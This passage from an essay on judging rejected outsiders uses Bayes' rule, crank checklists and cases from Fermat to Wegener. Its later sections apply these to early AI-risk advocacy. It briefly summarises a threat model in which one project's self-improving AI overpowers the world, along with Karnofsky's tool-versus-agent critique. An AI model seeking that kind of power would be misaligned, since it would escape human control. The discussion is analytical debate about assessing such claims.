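The gambit confuses two proportions. One is the share of right claims that people ridiculed, and the history of science has plenty of examples to offer there. The other is the share of ridiculed claims that are right, which is the one a listener needs. Bayes' rule connects them. In its odds form it is a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

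Odds are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a chance of 1 in 1,000 means odds of 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence raises the odds when this ratio is above one and lowers them when it is below one.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that one rejected outsider in 1,000 is right, and that experts ridicule half of the right claims and 95% of the wrong ones, turning down the rest politely. The likelihood ratio of ridicule is 0.50 divided by 0.95, or about 0.53. Ridicule therefore lowers the odds, from 1 to 999 to roughly 1 to 1,900. The same sum is easier to follow with 100,000 imaginary outsiders:

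| | Right | Wrong | Share who are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rejected outsiders | 100 | 99,900 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Those whom experts ridicule | 50 | 94,905 | about 1 in 1,900 |
| Those whom experts turn down politely | 50 | 4,995 | about 1 in 100 |

In this example, half of the outsiders who prove right will have been ridiculed. Even so, an outsider who was politely refused is nearly nineteen times as likely to be right as one who was ridiculed.

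The gambit would work if experts ridiculed a larger share of right claims than of wrong ones. That could be true, since most wrong claims probably get no reaction at all, like the manuscripts that Horgan threw away. If experts ridiculed half of the right claims but only a tenth of the wrong ones and ignored the rest of the wrong ones, the likelihood ratio would be 5. Ridicule would then be a mildly good sign, because it would show that somebody had noticed the claim, and the odds would improve to about 1 to 200. But to argue this way, an outsider has to know how often experts ridicule wrong claims, and a list of vindicated rebels contains no wrong claims to count.

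Other evidence must be strong to raise a rejected outsider's chances much. Ignoring the ridicule, a listener who starts at odds of 1 to 999 needs a likelihood ratio of about 53 to reach a 5% chance, and about 1,000 to reach even odds. Counting the ridicule, the listener needs ratios of about 100 and 1,900. A feature shared by nine in ten of the right outsiders and three in ten of the wrong ones gives a ratio of only 3, which leaves the chance at 0.3%. Several such ratios can be multiplied together only if the features are independent.

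A persuasive argument may be weaker evidence than it feels. Scott Sumner, the economist whose view of the Bank of Japan Yudkowsky borrowed, wrote for Econlib in 2022 about reading a scientist who rejects evolution and being unable to answer the objections. He would still refuse to believe them, because roughly 99% of scientists accept evolution and presumably have reasons for rejecting the objections that he would not yet know. A clever advocate of a false claim can also convince someone who has heard only one side, so a convincing argument raises the odds that the claim is true only slightly. Sumner says he would be much more impressed by people who sent him contrarian articles on climate change if they also sent the mainstream reply and explained why it was wrong.

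### Counting the failures

The figure of 1 in 1,000 was made up, and real figures are hard to find. The best counts come from a few famous mathematical problems that were eventually settled and for which someone had kept the letters people sent in.

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Pierre de Fermat claimed in about 1637 to have a proof but never wrote it down. Paul Wolfskehl, a Darmstadt physician who had turned to mathematics, left money for the first person to prove it. The announcement, *Prix Wolfskehl* (1908), put the prize at 100,000 marks. The academy in Göttingen that administered the prize registered 621 attempts in the first year. F. Schlichting, who dealt with the entries in the 1970s, told the mathematician Paulo Ribenboim that nobody had counted the total but the correspondence took up about three metres.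 The number theorist Edmund Landau is said to have had cards printed with blanks for the page and line of the first mistake. *Wiles plus Fermat equals a tidy sum* (Times Higher Education, 1997) reported that the prize went to Andrew Wiles, a professor at Princeton, in June 1997.

The first year's count puts a rough ceiling on the success rate. If one entry in 200 had been correct, there would have been only about a 4% chance of seeing 621 failures in a row. But the count is too small to distinguish a rate of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in a million. More seriously, not every entrant was an outsider, and some people presumably sent more than one proof. Only one solver could be first, so the share of successes would have been tiny even if the amateurs had been superb. The failures also reflect the difficulty of the problem at least as much as the quality of the people who tried it. Professionals failed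 too, and Wiles's own first version, in 1993, had a gap that took him and his former student Richard Taylor about a year to repair.

The Paris Academy of Sciences had received over 300 papers on squaring the circle since 1686, according to Jacob (2005) in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*. One of the last came from la Frainaye, a valet of the Duke of Orléans, who made π equal to 256/81 by defining the square root of any quantity as an eighth of it. On 3 May 1775 the Academy voted to stop accepting or examining papers on the subject. The minutes mention only the circle, but Jacob says the ban also covered perpetual motion and the trisection of the angle.

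Nobody had yet proved that squaring the circle was impossible; Ferdinand Lindemann did so in 1882. The academicians cited results by James Gregory and Newton that suggested it was impossible, a false rumour that governments had promised large rewards, and the ruin that the obsession had brought on several families. They also cited more than seventy years of experience, which had convinced them that correcting the papers was useless and that nothing would dissuade the circle-squarers. In effect, they argued from a base rate, the share of a comparable group for which something holds. They were right about the circle, so the policy lost them no true solutions. They did look at one more paper in 1777, perhaps because its title promised a proof of the impossibility, but it treated points as perfectly round bodies.

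The Academy's record is weaker evidence about outsiders in general than it looks. Squaring the circle is impossible, so the success rate was bound to be zero. The record is also a poor count of cranks, because most of the authors Jacob identified were wrong without behaving like cranks. Only about ten of the roughly 150 behaved unreasonably when they defended their work.

Rejected outsiders in mathematics have sometimes been right. In 1952 Kurt Heegner, a radio engineer and private scholar in Berlin, published a solution to a problem Gauss had posed about whole numbers. Mathematicians did not accept it, mainly because he had quoted part of an older work that they knew contained a mistake, although his proof did not depend on the mistake. Harold Stark published a proof that they did accept in 1967, two years after Heegner's death, and specialists then found that Heegner's had been essentially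 sound. No one seems to have counted the wrong solutions to Gauss's problem, so his case can't be used to estimate a rate either. All of this is compatible with a base rate of 1 in 1,000, but also with one ten times higher or far lower.

### Whether the counts carry over to unowned questions

All of these numbers come from questions that specialists already study. By 1908 mathematicians had spent more than two centuries on Fermat's theorem, and an amateur who knew only school algebra was unlikely to find something they had missed. On a neglected question, easy discoveries may still remain, and rejection is weaker evidence that a claim is wrong if nobody has examined it.

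Someone who says a neglected question deserves study also has much less to get right than someone who claims to have proved a theorem. And famous problems attract people partly because they are famous. Jacob traces the rumour of a reward for squaring the circle to a legacy of 1715 that paid for two Academy prizes. Newspapers garbled the terms, and about a tenth of the circle-squarers later asked for money. Obscure questions attract fewer such people, though a question about the end of the world might be an exception.

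Those considerations suggest a higher base rate on unowned questions, but at least one strong reason supports a lower one. Sumner describes an auction in which ten oil companies bid for the right to drill in a stretch of sea. Each estimates what the oil is worth, and the company with the highest estimate wins. Even if the ten estimates are right on average, the winner's is probably too high. Something similar can happen with neglected dangers. The people who rate a danger highest are the most likely to spend their free time speaking about it, so the estimates a listener hears will tend to be too high.

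No one can measure the rate either, because no institution like the Göttingen academy keeps and marks the letters about unowned questions. A listener has to estimate it from a comparison group, and the estimate depends heavily on which group they choose. In 2010, a listener could have grouped the early AI risk advocates with people who had announced the end of the world, all of whom had been wrong. (That record was inevitable, because nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction.) The listener could also have grouped them with scientists who had warned about the hazards of a new technology, who had sometimes been right. Neither group fits very well, and a listener who already had an opinion could have chosen the group that supported it.

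### Ramanujan's letter

Strong enough evidence can overcome a very low base rate. In January 1913 the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy received a letter from Srinivasa Ramanujan, a clerk at the Madras Port Trust who had no degree. It contained pages of formulas, almost all without proofs, and must have looked much like the letters in Göttingen. Ramanujan had already written to two other Cambridge mathematicians without success.

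In a 1936 lecture, Hardy recalled that he had recognised some of the formulas and could prove others, though with more effort than he had expected. A few defeated him completely. He had never seen anything like them, but decided they must be true because nobody would have had the imagination to invent them. He also considered fraud, but rejected it because he thought great mathematicians were more common than frauds of such extraordinary skill.

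That last step is Bayes' rule in words. A great mathematician writing from an office in Madras was extremely improbable, but a crank or fraud who could produce those formulas was even more improbable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one such letter in 100,000 comes from a mathematician of that rank, that half of these mathematicians would send something as good, and that one crank in ten million would. The likelihood ratio is then five million, and the odds that the writer is a great mathematician go from 99,999 to 1 against to about 50 to 1 in favour. After that, the missing degree hardly matters, and neither does the fact that some of the letter's claims, about prime numbers, were wrong. Ramanujan came to Cambridge in 1914, and the Royal Society elected him a fellow in 1918.

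The ratio was so large because Hardy could test the content. He knew which formulas were already in the literature and how hard the rest were, and he could prove some of them himself, which gave him reason to trust the others. Horgan could have learned very little from the same pages. An outsider with an unowned question may have nobody in Hardy's position to write to, and listeners must then rely on weaker signs with much smaller ratios.

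### When a bid that usually fails is worth making

In *Best Case Contrarians*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, Hanson considers what an outsider's success would be worth as well as how likely the outsider is to be right. He again concedes that contrarians are less accurate on average, but adds that groups can get stuck in conformity traps, in which each member does something harmful because the others do it. For example, investors buy what other investors are buying.

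Hanson's main illustration is salmon, which swim up dangerous rivers to mate. Only a third of them survive the journey, according to Hanson. He imagines one salmon at the river mouth that suggests mating there in safety. The others should wonder whether it is a weak swimmer, since weak swimmers have the most to gain from the idea. But it might also be unusually good at judging mates without the test of the river, or at seeing how harmful the journey is. On average such contrarians do worse in the ordinary contest, but they may be better at noticing when to leave it. Hanson argues that if success brings large gains and failure does little harm, most of their attempts should be expected to fail, but the attempts need not be mistakes.

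The reasoning is the same as for any long shot. A $1 bet that returns $100 if it wins breaks even at a 1% chance of winning. Someone who makes many such bets with a 3% chance of winning will lose about 97 times in 100 and still come out well ahead.

This can justify a hearing. If an hour's reading would reveal whether a claim was right, then even at the 1 in 1,900 chance of the ridiculed outsider in the example, the hour is well spent if a correct claim would be worth more than 1,900 such hours. But that value affects only the decision to read. It doesn't enter Bayes' rule, so the chance that the claim is right is still 1 in 1,900 until the reader finds something in the text that changes it. A larger commitment also puts more at risk than a hearing does. Hanson's salmon risks its own offspring and those of any volunteers, while an outsider who wants a government to change its policy is asking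 other people to bear the losses if the claim is wrong. A chance that justifies an hour of reading may be far too small to justify that.

The argument is easy to abuse. The chance needed to break even is the cost divided by the payoff, so anyone can make that chance as small as they like by claiming a larger payoff.

Several of the circle-squarers in Jacob's study told the Academy that their discovery would also give the longitude at sea, and asked for a reward. Ships and lives depended on finding longitude, and in 1714 Britain had offered up to £20,000 for a solution. But squaring the circle would not have helped, because the two problems are mathematically unrelated. A listener therefore has to judge both whether a claim is likely to be right and whether it would bring the promised benefit if it were, and the second deserves as much suspicion as the first.

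Jacques Mathulon, a doctor in Lyon, promised before a notary to pay nearly 3,000 gold louis to anyone who could prove his squaring of the circle wrong, which gave others a financial reason to read it. The academician François Nicole published a refutation in 1727. Mathulon was not persuaded, and a court had to make him pay. The Academy's list of reports includes another squaring by a Mathulon in 1732.

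## What lists of crank signs measure

People who get many letters from cranks notice how alike the letters are, and some have listed the common features. A reader with such a list can hope to recognise a crank without finding the mistake in the theory. But most of the list-makers worked in or near physics, and they had usually satisfied themselves that the theories were wrong before they looked at how the authors wrote.

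### Three lists

Martin Gardner described the signs of a crank in his 1952 survey of pseudoscience, *In the Name of Science*, which the skeptic Michael Shermer quotes in *Hermits and Cranks* (Scientific American, 2002). Gardner thought the most important sign was that cranks work in almost total isolation from their colleagues. The second was a tendency towards paranoia, which he said took five forms: the crank considers himself a genius, regards his colleagues as blockheads, believes they persecute him, attacks the greatest scientists and the best-established theories, and often writes in jargon he has coined himself.

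Gardner meant isolation from other scientists, not from the public. He warned that a crank might have a million followers, but he expected people to lose interest in one of his own examples, L. Ron Hubbard, whom the Church of Scientology now reveres as its founder.

The mathematical physicist John Baez turned the signs into a scoring system. An early version appears in NZ Skeptics' *The Crackpot Index* (1993), with the remark that many of the theories on computer bulletin boards were surprisingly similar in style. According to the note that introduces him in Baez's *A Simple Method for Rating Potentially Revolutionary Contributions to Physics*, he learned to spot the signs by moderating a physics newsgroup, and eventually quit. In the 1998 version, Baez, in *The Crackpot Index*, starts every author on minus five points and adds more for 36 offences, including these:

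| What the author does | Points |
|---|---|
| Makes a statement that is widely agreed to be false | 1 |
| Sticks to such a statement despite careful correction | 5 |
| Writes a word in capital letters | 5 |
| Offers prize money to anyone who finds a flaw | 10 |
| Mentions past ridicule in self-defence | 20 |
| Praises the theory without ever explaining it | 20 |
| Compares himself to Galileo | 40 |
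| Claims a revolutionary theory but gives no concrete testable predictions | 50 |

The points are a joke, not measurements, but adding them up is still instructive. If James Smith had kept his letters polite, he would have earned one point for his value of π and five for sticking to it after Hamilton's proof, for a total of one after the five-point starting credit. A correct theory whose author typed eleven words in capitals would score 50. More than half of the 36 items concern how authors talk about themselves and their opponents.

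*The Alternative-Science Respectability Checklist* (Preposterous Universe, 2007), by the physicist Sean Carroll, is a shorter list, addressed with heavy sarcasm to the lonely genius who wants a fair hearing. First, the genius should learn what the field already knows. Second, he should make an honest attempt to answer the obvious objections. Carroll describes a cosmologist who glances at a paper that seems to break a well-understood rule, looks for a paragraph explaining why the rule doesn't apply, and throws the paper away if there isn't one. Third, the genius should present the discovery completely and clearly enough for others to use it without him. Carroll has had long and fruitless discussions with people who asked him for an experimental result so that they could explain it with their theory, when he wanted a theory that anyone could use to predict the result.

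None of the three items is about tone, although Carroll does add at the end that the reader is not Galileo.

### How laypeople can judge experts

Philosophers have approached the same problem from the listener's side. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a novice hearing a disagreement between two people who both claim to be experts. The novice could try to settle the question alone, but *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising, because training gives the experts a large advantage. Goldman instead has the novice assess the speakers, using five sources of evidence: their arguments, whether other experts agree with them, what people who assess experts think of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

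Much of an expert's argument is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that a novice can't tell whether its statements are true. But the novice can still follow the debate. If one speaker has a rebuttal for every piece of evidence her opponent offers, and he never rebuts hers, Goldman takes this as a fallible sign that she knows more. Goldman puts much less trust in quick, smooth answers, since a skilled debater or a well-coached witness can give those without knowing much.

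Goldman treats credentials as a form of agreement, because examiners certify students who have mastered the methods the examiners consider fundamental and who accept what they regard as the basic facts. Agreement is weaker evidence when people have copied their opinion from someone else. In Goldman's example, a guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a novice who polls a thousand of them learns no more than by asking the guru.

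Elizabeth Anderson is more optimistic. In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), she argues that anyone with an ordinary education and access to the web can easily apply her criteria to global warming. The first is expertise, which she ranks from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields and then active researchers, to leaders who have won major prizes. The second is honesty, and conflicts of interest, plagiarism, invented data and a habit of misrepresenting opponents all count against it. The third is epistemic responsibility, which people fail if they avoid peer review, refuse to share their data without a good reason, or tell the press about their findings before telling their colleagues. Choosing to associate with crackpots also counts against them. She thinks laypeople should suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus.

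Anderson gives an example of a failure that a layperson could spot. Someone who denies evolution says there are no transitional fossils. A palaeontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are none. A listener who knows no palaeontology can see that the denier hasn't answered. If the denier had said that two of the animals were reptiles, he would have given an answer of the right form, but the listener would have needed help to find out that it was false.

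### Which signs bear on truth

It helps to separate manner, social position and conduct toward evidence. Manner is how people present themselves, from their spelling to the degrees they mention. Social position is whom they work with and where they publish. Conduct toward evidence is how they respond to reasons to think they are wrong, and whether they have said anything definite enough to be wrong.

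An author's manner is probably some help in spotting cranks in physics, or Baez would not have noticed a pattern. But a sign's likelihood ratio also depends on how often serious outsiders show it, and a newsgroup moderator presumably meets few of them. Many fringe authors also have good manners. For *The Ecology of Fringe Science and its Bearing on Policy* (2016), Collins, Bartlett and Reyes-Galindo interviewed 17 physicists outside the mainstream and attended three of their conferences. They found that nearly all the papers looked like regular physics. To illustrate this, they print an extract from a fringe journal next to one from arXiv, the server where most physics papers first appear, without saying which is which. Credentials were no better a guide, since at least nine of the 23 speakers at a fringe conference in Baltimore in 2014 had doctoral-level degrees in physics or a related subject.

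Professionals can often tell pioneers from cranks anyway. Michael Berry, a former editor of the *Proceedings of the Royal Society*, said that one knows instantly when a paper is junk, but added that its author is serious and has thought hard about it. Laypeople don't have that ability because it comes from years in the field.

Scientists also rely a good deal on social position. Collins and colleagues describe the controls on arXiv as essentially social. Since 2004 new contributors have needed endorsement from established ones, and the founder, Paul Ginsparg, described the community as "our friends and the friends of our friends". Moderators move some papers into a category called General Physics, about 30 a month compared with roughly 3,500 in the specialist sections. Physicists take these papers less seriously, but this isn't explained on the site, so a member of the public who downloaded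 one wouldn't know. When researchers on gravitational waves had to explain why they ignored a published paper attacking the basis of their work, they mentioned its style and said they had never heard of the author or the journal. Those are sensible reasons for busy people to ignore a paper, but they have little to do with its argument.

A subject's social position can change a great deal without any change in the facts. For long periods physicists did not consider the foundations of quantum theory a respectable topic. A group of mostly working physicists formed at Berkeley in 1975, called itself the Fundamental Fysiks Group, and applied quantum physics to telepathy, among other things. One member, John Clauser, shared a Nobel Prize in 2022 for his experiments on entangled particles. The historian David Kaiser has argued that the group's work proved very valuable to quantum computing and cryptography.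 By 2015 large groups at Oxford, Cambridge and several other British universities were working on quantum foundations. (Telepathy has not had the same success.)

Isolation is also an unreliable sign of a crank. Grigori Perelman posted the missing steps in a proof of the Poincaré conjecture online and never submitted them to a journal. Other mathematicians were able to check his argument and found that it was right, even though bypassing journals looks bad by Anderson's standard. Wiles worked on Fermat's theorem mostly in secret for about seven years. When a colleague found the gap in his proof, he acknowledged it and went back to work.

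Conduct is more closely connected to truth than a polite tone is, because people who take objections seriously will drop or repair some of their mistakes. The claims they keep should on average be better than the ones they started with. But people who conduct themselves well can still be wrong. University parapsychologists, who look for evidence of things like telepathy, run careful experiments, analyse them statistically and publish in peer-reviewed journals. Collins and colleagues found that parapsychology differed in practice from mainstream science only in having gone so long without a breakthrough that other scientists had stopped paying attention. If there is no telepathy, these researchers are serious outsiders who were mistaken.

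The same study did find one kind of conduct that set parts of the fringe apart, which Collins and colleagues call pathological individualism. Ordinary science has to balance individual originality with the authority of shared results. The Natural Philosophy Alliance, which organised the Baltimore conference, declared that it accepted no authority except logic and empirical data. Taken literally, this would prevent its members from trusting anybody else's measurements. Some members believed that the Earth was expanding and others that electricity governed the universe, and they shared mainly an opposition to mainstream physics. The organisation split in two that summer. Collins and colleagues apply the term to institutions, so it does not cover a mathematician working alone. They advise policymakers to take a group less seriously if it is driven mainly by opposition to the mainstream, which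 an outsider could notice without understanding the physics.

### When there is no field to be outside

Many of these signs depend on a field already existing. Gardner's crank is isolated from his colleagues, but the first person to work on a question outside any existing field has no colleagues. Nobody would be in the upper part of Anderson's scale of expertise on that question. Caldwell, in *The PrimePages' Crackpot index*, adapts Baez's list for claims about prime numbers and subtracts five points for each refereed publication in a closely related area of mathematics. Nobody can earn that credit on a subject without journals or referees.

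Anderson's rule about associating with crackpots is especially harsh on pioneers of neglected questions. Odd people are often the first to take up a question that respectable people avoid, so anyone serious who joins them will seem to be keeping bad company. Her advice to suspend judgment until there is a consensus could also mean waiting indefinitely when nobody is working towards one. Carroll's demand for basic competence has the same problem as De Morgan's rule about previous knowledge.

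| Sign | Kind | On an unowned question |
|---|---|---|
| Boasting, capital letters, comparisons to Galileo | Manner | Easy to see, but weak |
| Lack of degrees | Manner | No degree in the subject may exist |
| Working apart from colleagues | Social position | There may be no colleagues |
| Publishing outside recognised journals | Social position | No journal may cover the subject |
| Ignoring objections | Conduct | Visible once somebody objects |
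| Making no definite predictions | Conduct | Visible |
| Having been wrong before | Conduct | Visible if earlier claims were checkable |

The signs about conduct survive best, and they supply three of the four markers. Engagement with critics is Carroll's second item, and the denier in Anderson's example does not engage with critics. The marker of quantitative claims comes from Carroll's third item and from the offence that Baez scores at 50 points. Baez's rule would also count against some professionals, since a few string theorists have argued that their theories should not need support from observation. Track records are the last of Goldman's five sources.

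Success in recruiting mainstream researchers is a social sign, but it avoids some of the problems with using isolation as a sign, since pioneers have little control over whether they have colleagues at the start. A listener can wait and see whether trained people from neighbouring fields, who had no prior reason to agree, join the outsider after examining the work. Goldman's example of the guru shows why the recruits' training and independence matter, because recruits who learned everything they know about the subject from the outsider add much less evidence than recruits who could have found a mistake.

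One of Goldman's sources, interests and biases, is not among the four. It helps expose paid advocacy, such as the research that tobacco companies bought to create doubt about the dangers of smoking. But many cranks are sincere, and some lose money over their claims, as Mathulon did. The early AI risk advocates had a clear interest in alarming people, because they ran institutes that depended on donations or grants. Nearly anyone who works full-time on a neglected danger has a similar interest, whether or not the danger is real.

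### "Clearly written by a crank"

In 2017 the software engineer Jeff Kaufman asked machine-learning researchers what they thought about the risks of superintelligence. One had a very low opinion of Yudkowsky and everything connected with him, and gave as an example "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", which the researcher considered obviously the work of a crank. Kaufman admits in *Yudkowsky and MIRI* (2017) that he at first took the text for a parody.

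Yudkowsky wrote the page in 2003, when he was about 24, for people who hoped to help build the AI he was planning. He called it a seed AI, which LessWrong's *Seed AI* defines as an AI that would improve itself by repeatedly rewriting its own code until it matched or exceeded human reasoning. He told applicants that places for "nongeniuses" might be limited and that competition for them would be very tight. He was tempted to say that "a doctorate in AI would be negatively useful", but he would not hold anyone's reckless youth against them. He said that much of the page was there to scare people away, and that those he eventually hired would not have needed to read all of it. He expected to write the program in Java. An earlier effort had tried to create a new programming language, Flare, whose promoters announced that it contained concepts nobody had seen before.

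Readers using Gardner's list would recognise the claim to genius, the contempt for people with training and the private vocabulary. They would not find complaints of persecution, at least in the passages Kaufman quotes.

Yudkowsky's circle had already come across such lists. In February 1998, somebody posted *Crackpot Index*, a copy of Baez's items, to the mailing list of the Extropians, a group of enthusiasts for future technology. The poster suggested that members take several of the items to heart. In a 1999 message to the same mailing list, *Re: Eliezer's Seed AI concept*, Yudkowsky answered questions about his plan. He called it his life goal and worried about whether there would be an Internet capable of running the program.

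Kaufman wrote to ask Yudkowsky whether he had thought the 2003 text reasonable at the time. Kaufman suggested that Yudkowsky might feel like a scientist looking back at an old paper he would no longer write because science had moved on, or that he might want to retract the text. Yudkowsky skimmed it and said it was more like the first. This answer is rather thin, because the remark about doctorates was never a scientific result that could go out of date in that way.

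Tone alone does not explain the researcher's dislike. Kaufman reports a similarly negative response to Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), which has an abstract, builds on work by established psychologists and was written for an edited academic book. The researcher may have seen real faults in it, which Kaufman did not feel qualified to judge, or the first impression may have influenced the second. Yudkowsky's earlier report, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), was also conventional in form, and analysed how AI minds might differ from human ones and how designers could make them benevolent. But the institute he had co-founded published it, so a reader who judged by venue would have discounted it.

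In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan describes "the arrogance of the autodidact" in Yudkowsky's writings as part of his charm.

Bostrom gave the same warning as Yudkowsky about very capable machines with the wrong goals, but he wrote about it very differently. *Superintelligence* has careful definitions and long endnotes, and it was published by a university press. In the preface, Bostrom warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong. It would score very low on Baez's index. Someone who became less worried about such machines after reading Yudkowsky's page and more worried after reading Bostrom's book, purely because of how they were written, would be mistaking information about the two writers for information about machines.

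Manner matters more when a reader has to take the author's word. Yudkowsky was asking for trust when he wrote about how talented his team would be, and someone who overrates himself will probably overrate his project too. The failed forecasts in his early writings are more direct evidence that he overrated his project. The argument about goals did not depend on his talent, and readers could check each step in either man's version. Bostrom's tone was calm, but he drew on Yudkowsky's work, so counting them as two independent experts would count some of the same thinking twice.

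Kaufman wondered whether to consider the 2003 text when evaluating MIRI in 2017. A donor could reasonably still have given it some weight, because donors have to trust the judgment of the people who will spend their money. But the text gave hardly any reason to think that advanced AI would be safe.

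## Engagement with critics

A listener who can't judge an objection can still see how the outsider responds to it. Suppose a physicist points out that a new theory breaks a well-established law. If the outsider has a good answer, he can give it in an afternoon, and the theory will look better for it. If he has none, he must admit the problem, change the theory, or write something that only looks like an answer. Hard questions are therefore a bigger problem for people without answers, so serious outsiders should welcome them more often than cranks do.

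This reasoning works only for the strongest objection. Almost anyone can answer a weak one, and radical claims attract plenty of those. James Smith wrote back to De Morgan again and again, but he never accepted Hamilton's proof.

### From replying to conceding

Engagement comes in steps, and each is harder than the one before for someone with nothing good to say.

| Step | What it costs someone with no answer |
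|---|---|
| Replying at all | Some time |
| Stating the critic's view so that the critic accepts it | The chance to refute an easier objection instead |
| Saying what would change one's mind | An escape route if the evidence turns out badly |
| Submitting work to reviewers one did not choose | Control over who judges it |
| Conceding in public | Reputation, and perhaps supporters and money |

The lower rows matter more, as an example with invented numbers shows. If nine in ten serious outsiders reply to their critics and eight in ten cranks do, a reply has a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, so it is almost useless as evidence. If four in ten serious outsiders at some point publicly give up a claim that mattered to them, and only one in twenty cranks does, the ratio is 8. The ratio for whether the claim is true must be smaller, because many serious outsiders are mistaken.

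Admitting a misprint is easy, so it counts for less than conceding a flaw in an argument the claim depends on. A concession also counts for more if a critic drew it out before events made it unavoidable. But someone who is right should not give up the central claim, so a pioneer may look as stubborn about it as a crank. They are more likely to differ in how they treat the supporting arguments.

### Wegener and Velikovsky

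Alfred Wegener, Bunn's one candidate for a modern Galileo, was a German meteorologist with no standing in geology. In 1912 he proposed that the continents had once formed a single mass and since drifted apart. He published *The Origin of Continents and Oceans* in 1915 and revised it in 1920, 1922 and 1929, as objections and new evidence came in.

Wegener never overcame the objection that no known force could move the continents. He had suggested the Earth's rotation and the tides, but the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys calculated that these forces were far too weak. In the 1929 edition of his book, Wegener admitted that nobody had yet explained what moved the continents, writing that "the Newton of drift theory has not yet appeared." He still believed in drift because he had separate evidence for it, including matching rocks and fossils on both sides of the Atlantic. As a test, he predicted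 that repeated measurements would show Greenland moving away from Europe. He thought they already showed it moving many metres a year, but the measurements were bad and the real rate is a few centimetres at most. Most geologists did not accept that continents move until the 1960s, more than thirty years after his death.

Not everyone at the time thought Wegener took criticism well. The British geologist Philip Lake complained in 1922 that he was advocating a cause instead of seeking the truth. Lake wrote this before the admission of 1929, but his complaint shows that observers can disagree about the same conduct.

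In *Worlds in Collision* (1950), the psychiatrist Immanuel Velikovsky argued that Jupiter had ejected Venus as a comet, which passed close to the Earth about 3,500 years ago and caused disasters that ancient texts record. Astronomers objected that nothing could have moved such a body into Venus's nearly circular orbit in so short a time. Velikovsky answered critics in *Harper's* magazine in 1951, faced Carl Sagan and others at a scientific meeting in 1974, and wrote rebuttals for journals that his supporters ran. He appealed to electrical and magnetic forces without showing that they were strong enough, and he gave up none of his main claims.

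Velikovsky had a real grievance. Some astronomers, including Harlow Shapley, had pressured his publisher, Macmillan, which sold many textbooks to universities. Macmillan handed the book to another firm although it was a best-seller. This was bad behaviour, but it didn't help his theory explain the orbit of Venus.

Wegener's printed contribution to a 1926 symposium on continental drift in New York was a few pages long. Velikovsky wrote far more in his own defence, so anyone who measured engagement by volume would have wrongly ranked him above Wegener. The comparison shows that the length of a reply is the wrong thing to measure, though a pair chosen with hindsight can't show how often engagement with critics distinguishes pioneers from cranks.

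### The debate with Hanson

In November and December 2008, Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about self-improving AI on Overcoming Bias, the blog they both wrote for at the time. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI might improve itself from modest ability until it could overpower the rest of the world. Hanson expected many teams to trade and copy improvements, so none would get very far ahead.

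Hanson's main objection came from economic history. Farming and industry had each made the economy grow much faster, but neither had let one small group take over the world. Yudkowsky replied that the same kind of human brain had done the inventing throughout, so history offered little evidence about a machine that could redesign its own intelligence. He pointed out that fairly modest changes in the brain had separated people from chimpanzees. Hanson answered that people owe much of their advantage to sharing what they learn, an explanation that better fitted his own view.

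Hanson also wanted to see that Yudkowsky's concepts worked on familiar cases before anyone applied them to the future. Yudkowsky discussed several, including Douglas Engelbart, the computing pioneer who hoped to build tools that would help people build better tools. But he added that a handful of historical cases could fit many theories. That was a fair point against Hanson's theory too, but it left Yudkowsky's theory without the support Hanson had asked for.

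Hanson and Yudkowsky had more trouble restating each other's views. Hanson summarised Yudkowsky's position more than once, and Yudkowsky answered one summary by publishing a list of his beliefs without the arguments for them. Neither man conceded the main question. They also failed to agree on an observation that would settle it, although both made forecasts that later events could test.

Yudkowsky engaged with critics better than Smith or Velikovsky did. Hanson was well informed and showed no sign of being persuaded, and Yudkowsky spent weeks answering his arguments in front of readers who could compare the replies with what Hanson had said. This is good evidence that Yudkowsky was willing to argue, but weaker evidence that he was willing to change his mind, since the debate never required him to.

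### A donor's critique

GiveWell, a charity evaluator, put a different kind of pressure on the Singularity Institute because it could influence donors. GiveWell (2010) called it a shame that many people laughed off discussion of the risks from AI, but did not consider the institute a strong choice for donors. The next year, Jaan Tallinn, one of the engineers behind Skype and a supporter of the institute, discussed the issues with Karnofsky in a long written exchange (Tallinn and Karnofsky, 2011).

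Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, then explained publicly why GiveWell would not recommend it. The institute wanted to develop a theory of "Friendliness" that would allow someone to give a superhuman AI safe goals. Karnofsky had three main objections:

- Even if a hundred of the best-qualified people had checked the proof that such a machine was safe, he put the chance of disaster on switching it on above 90%, because nobody could have tested the theory beforehand.
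- The institute had neglected a safer design. Google Maps works out a route and displays it, and the user decides whether to follow it. Karnofsky called this a tool, in contrast to an agent, which carries out its own plan. He thought a very intelligent program could also be a tool.
- He put the chance above 90% that the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant for the AI that people actually built.

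He was just as critical of the organisation. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. It had few impressive endorsements and seemed to avoid goals that would show whether it was succeeding. He also thought it doubted itself too little for a group with such strong claims and so little outside support. When people rejected its arguments, he thought, the institute often concluded that they were less rational, when it should have improved or re-examined the arguments.

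Karnofsky had sent a draft to Muehlhauser, the institute's director, who allowed him to publish a reply alongside the critique. Muehlhauser wrote that the complaints were generally either correct, especially about past competence, or incorrect but not answered in clear writing. Saying that the answers hadn't been written clearly concedes rather little, since any crank might say the same. But agreeing that some complaints were correct was a real admission, made to a critic who was advising donors not to give to the institute.

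Karnofsky also offered to read up to 50,000 words of official reply. In the comments under *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (Muehlhauser, 2012), the institute designated three pieces, totaling 13,940 words, as its answer. One was a reply about tools, in which Yudkowsky openly left Karnofsky's other points to his colleagues.

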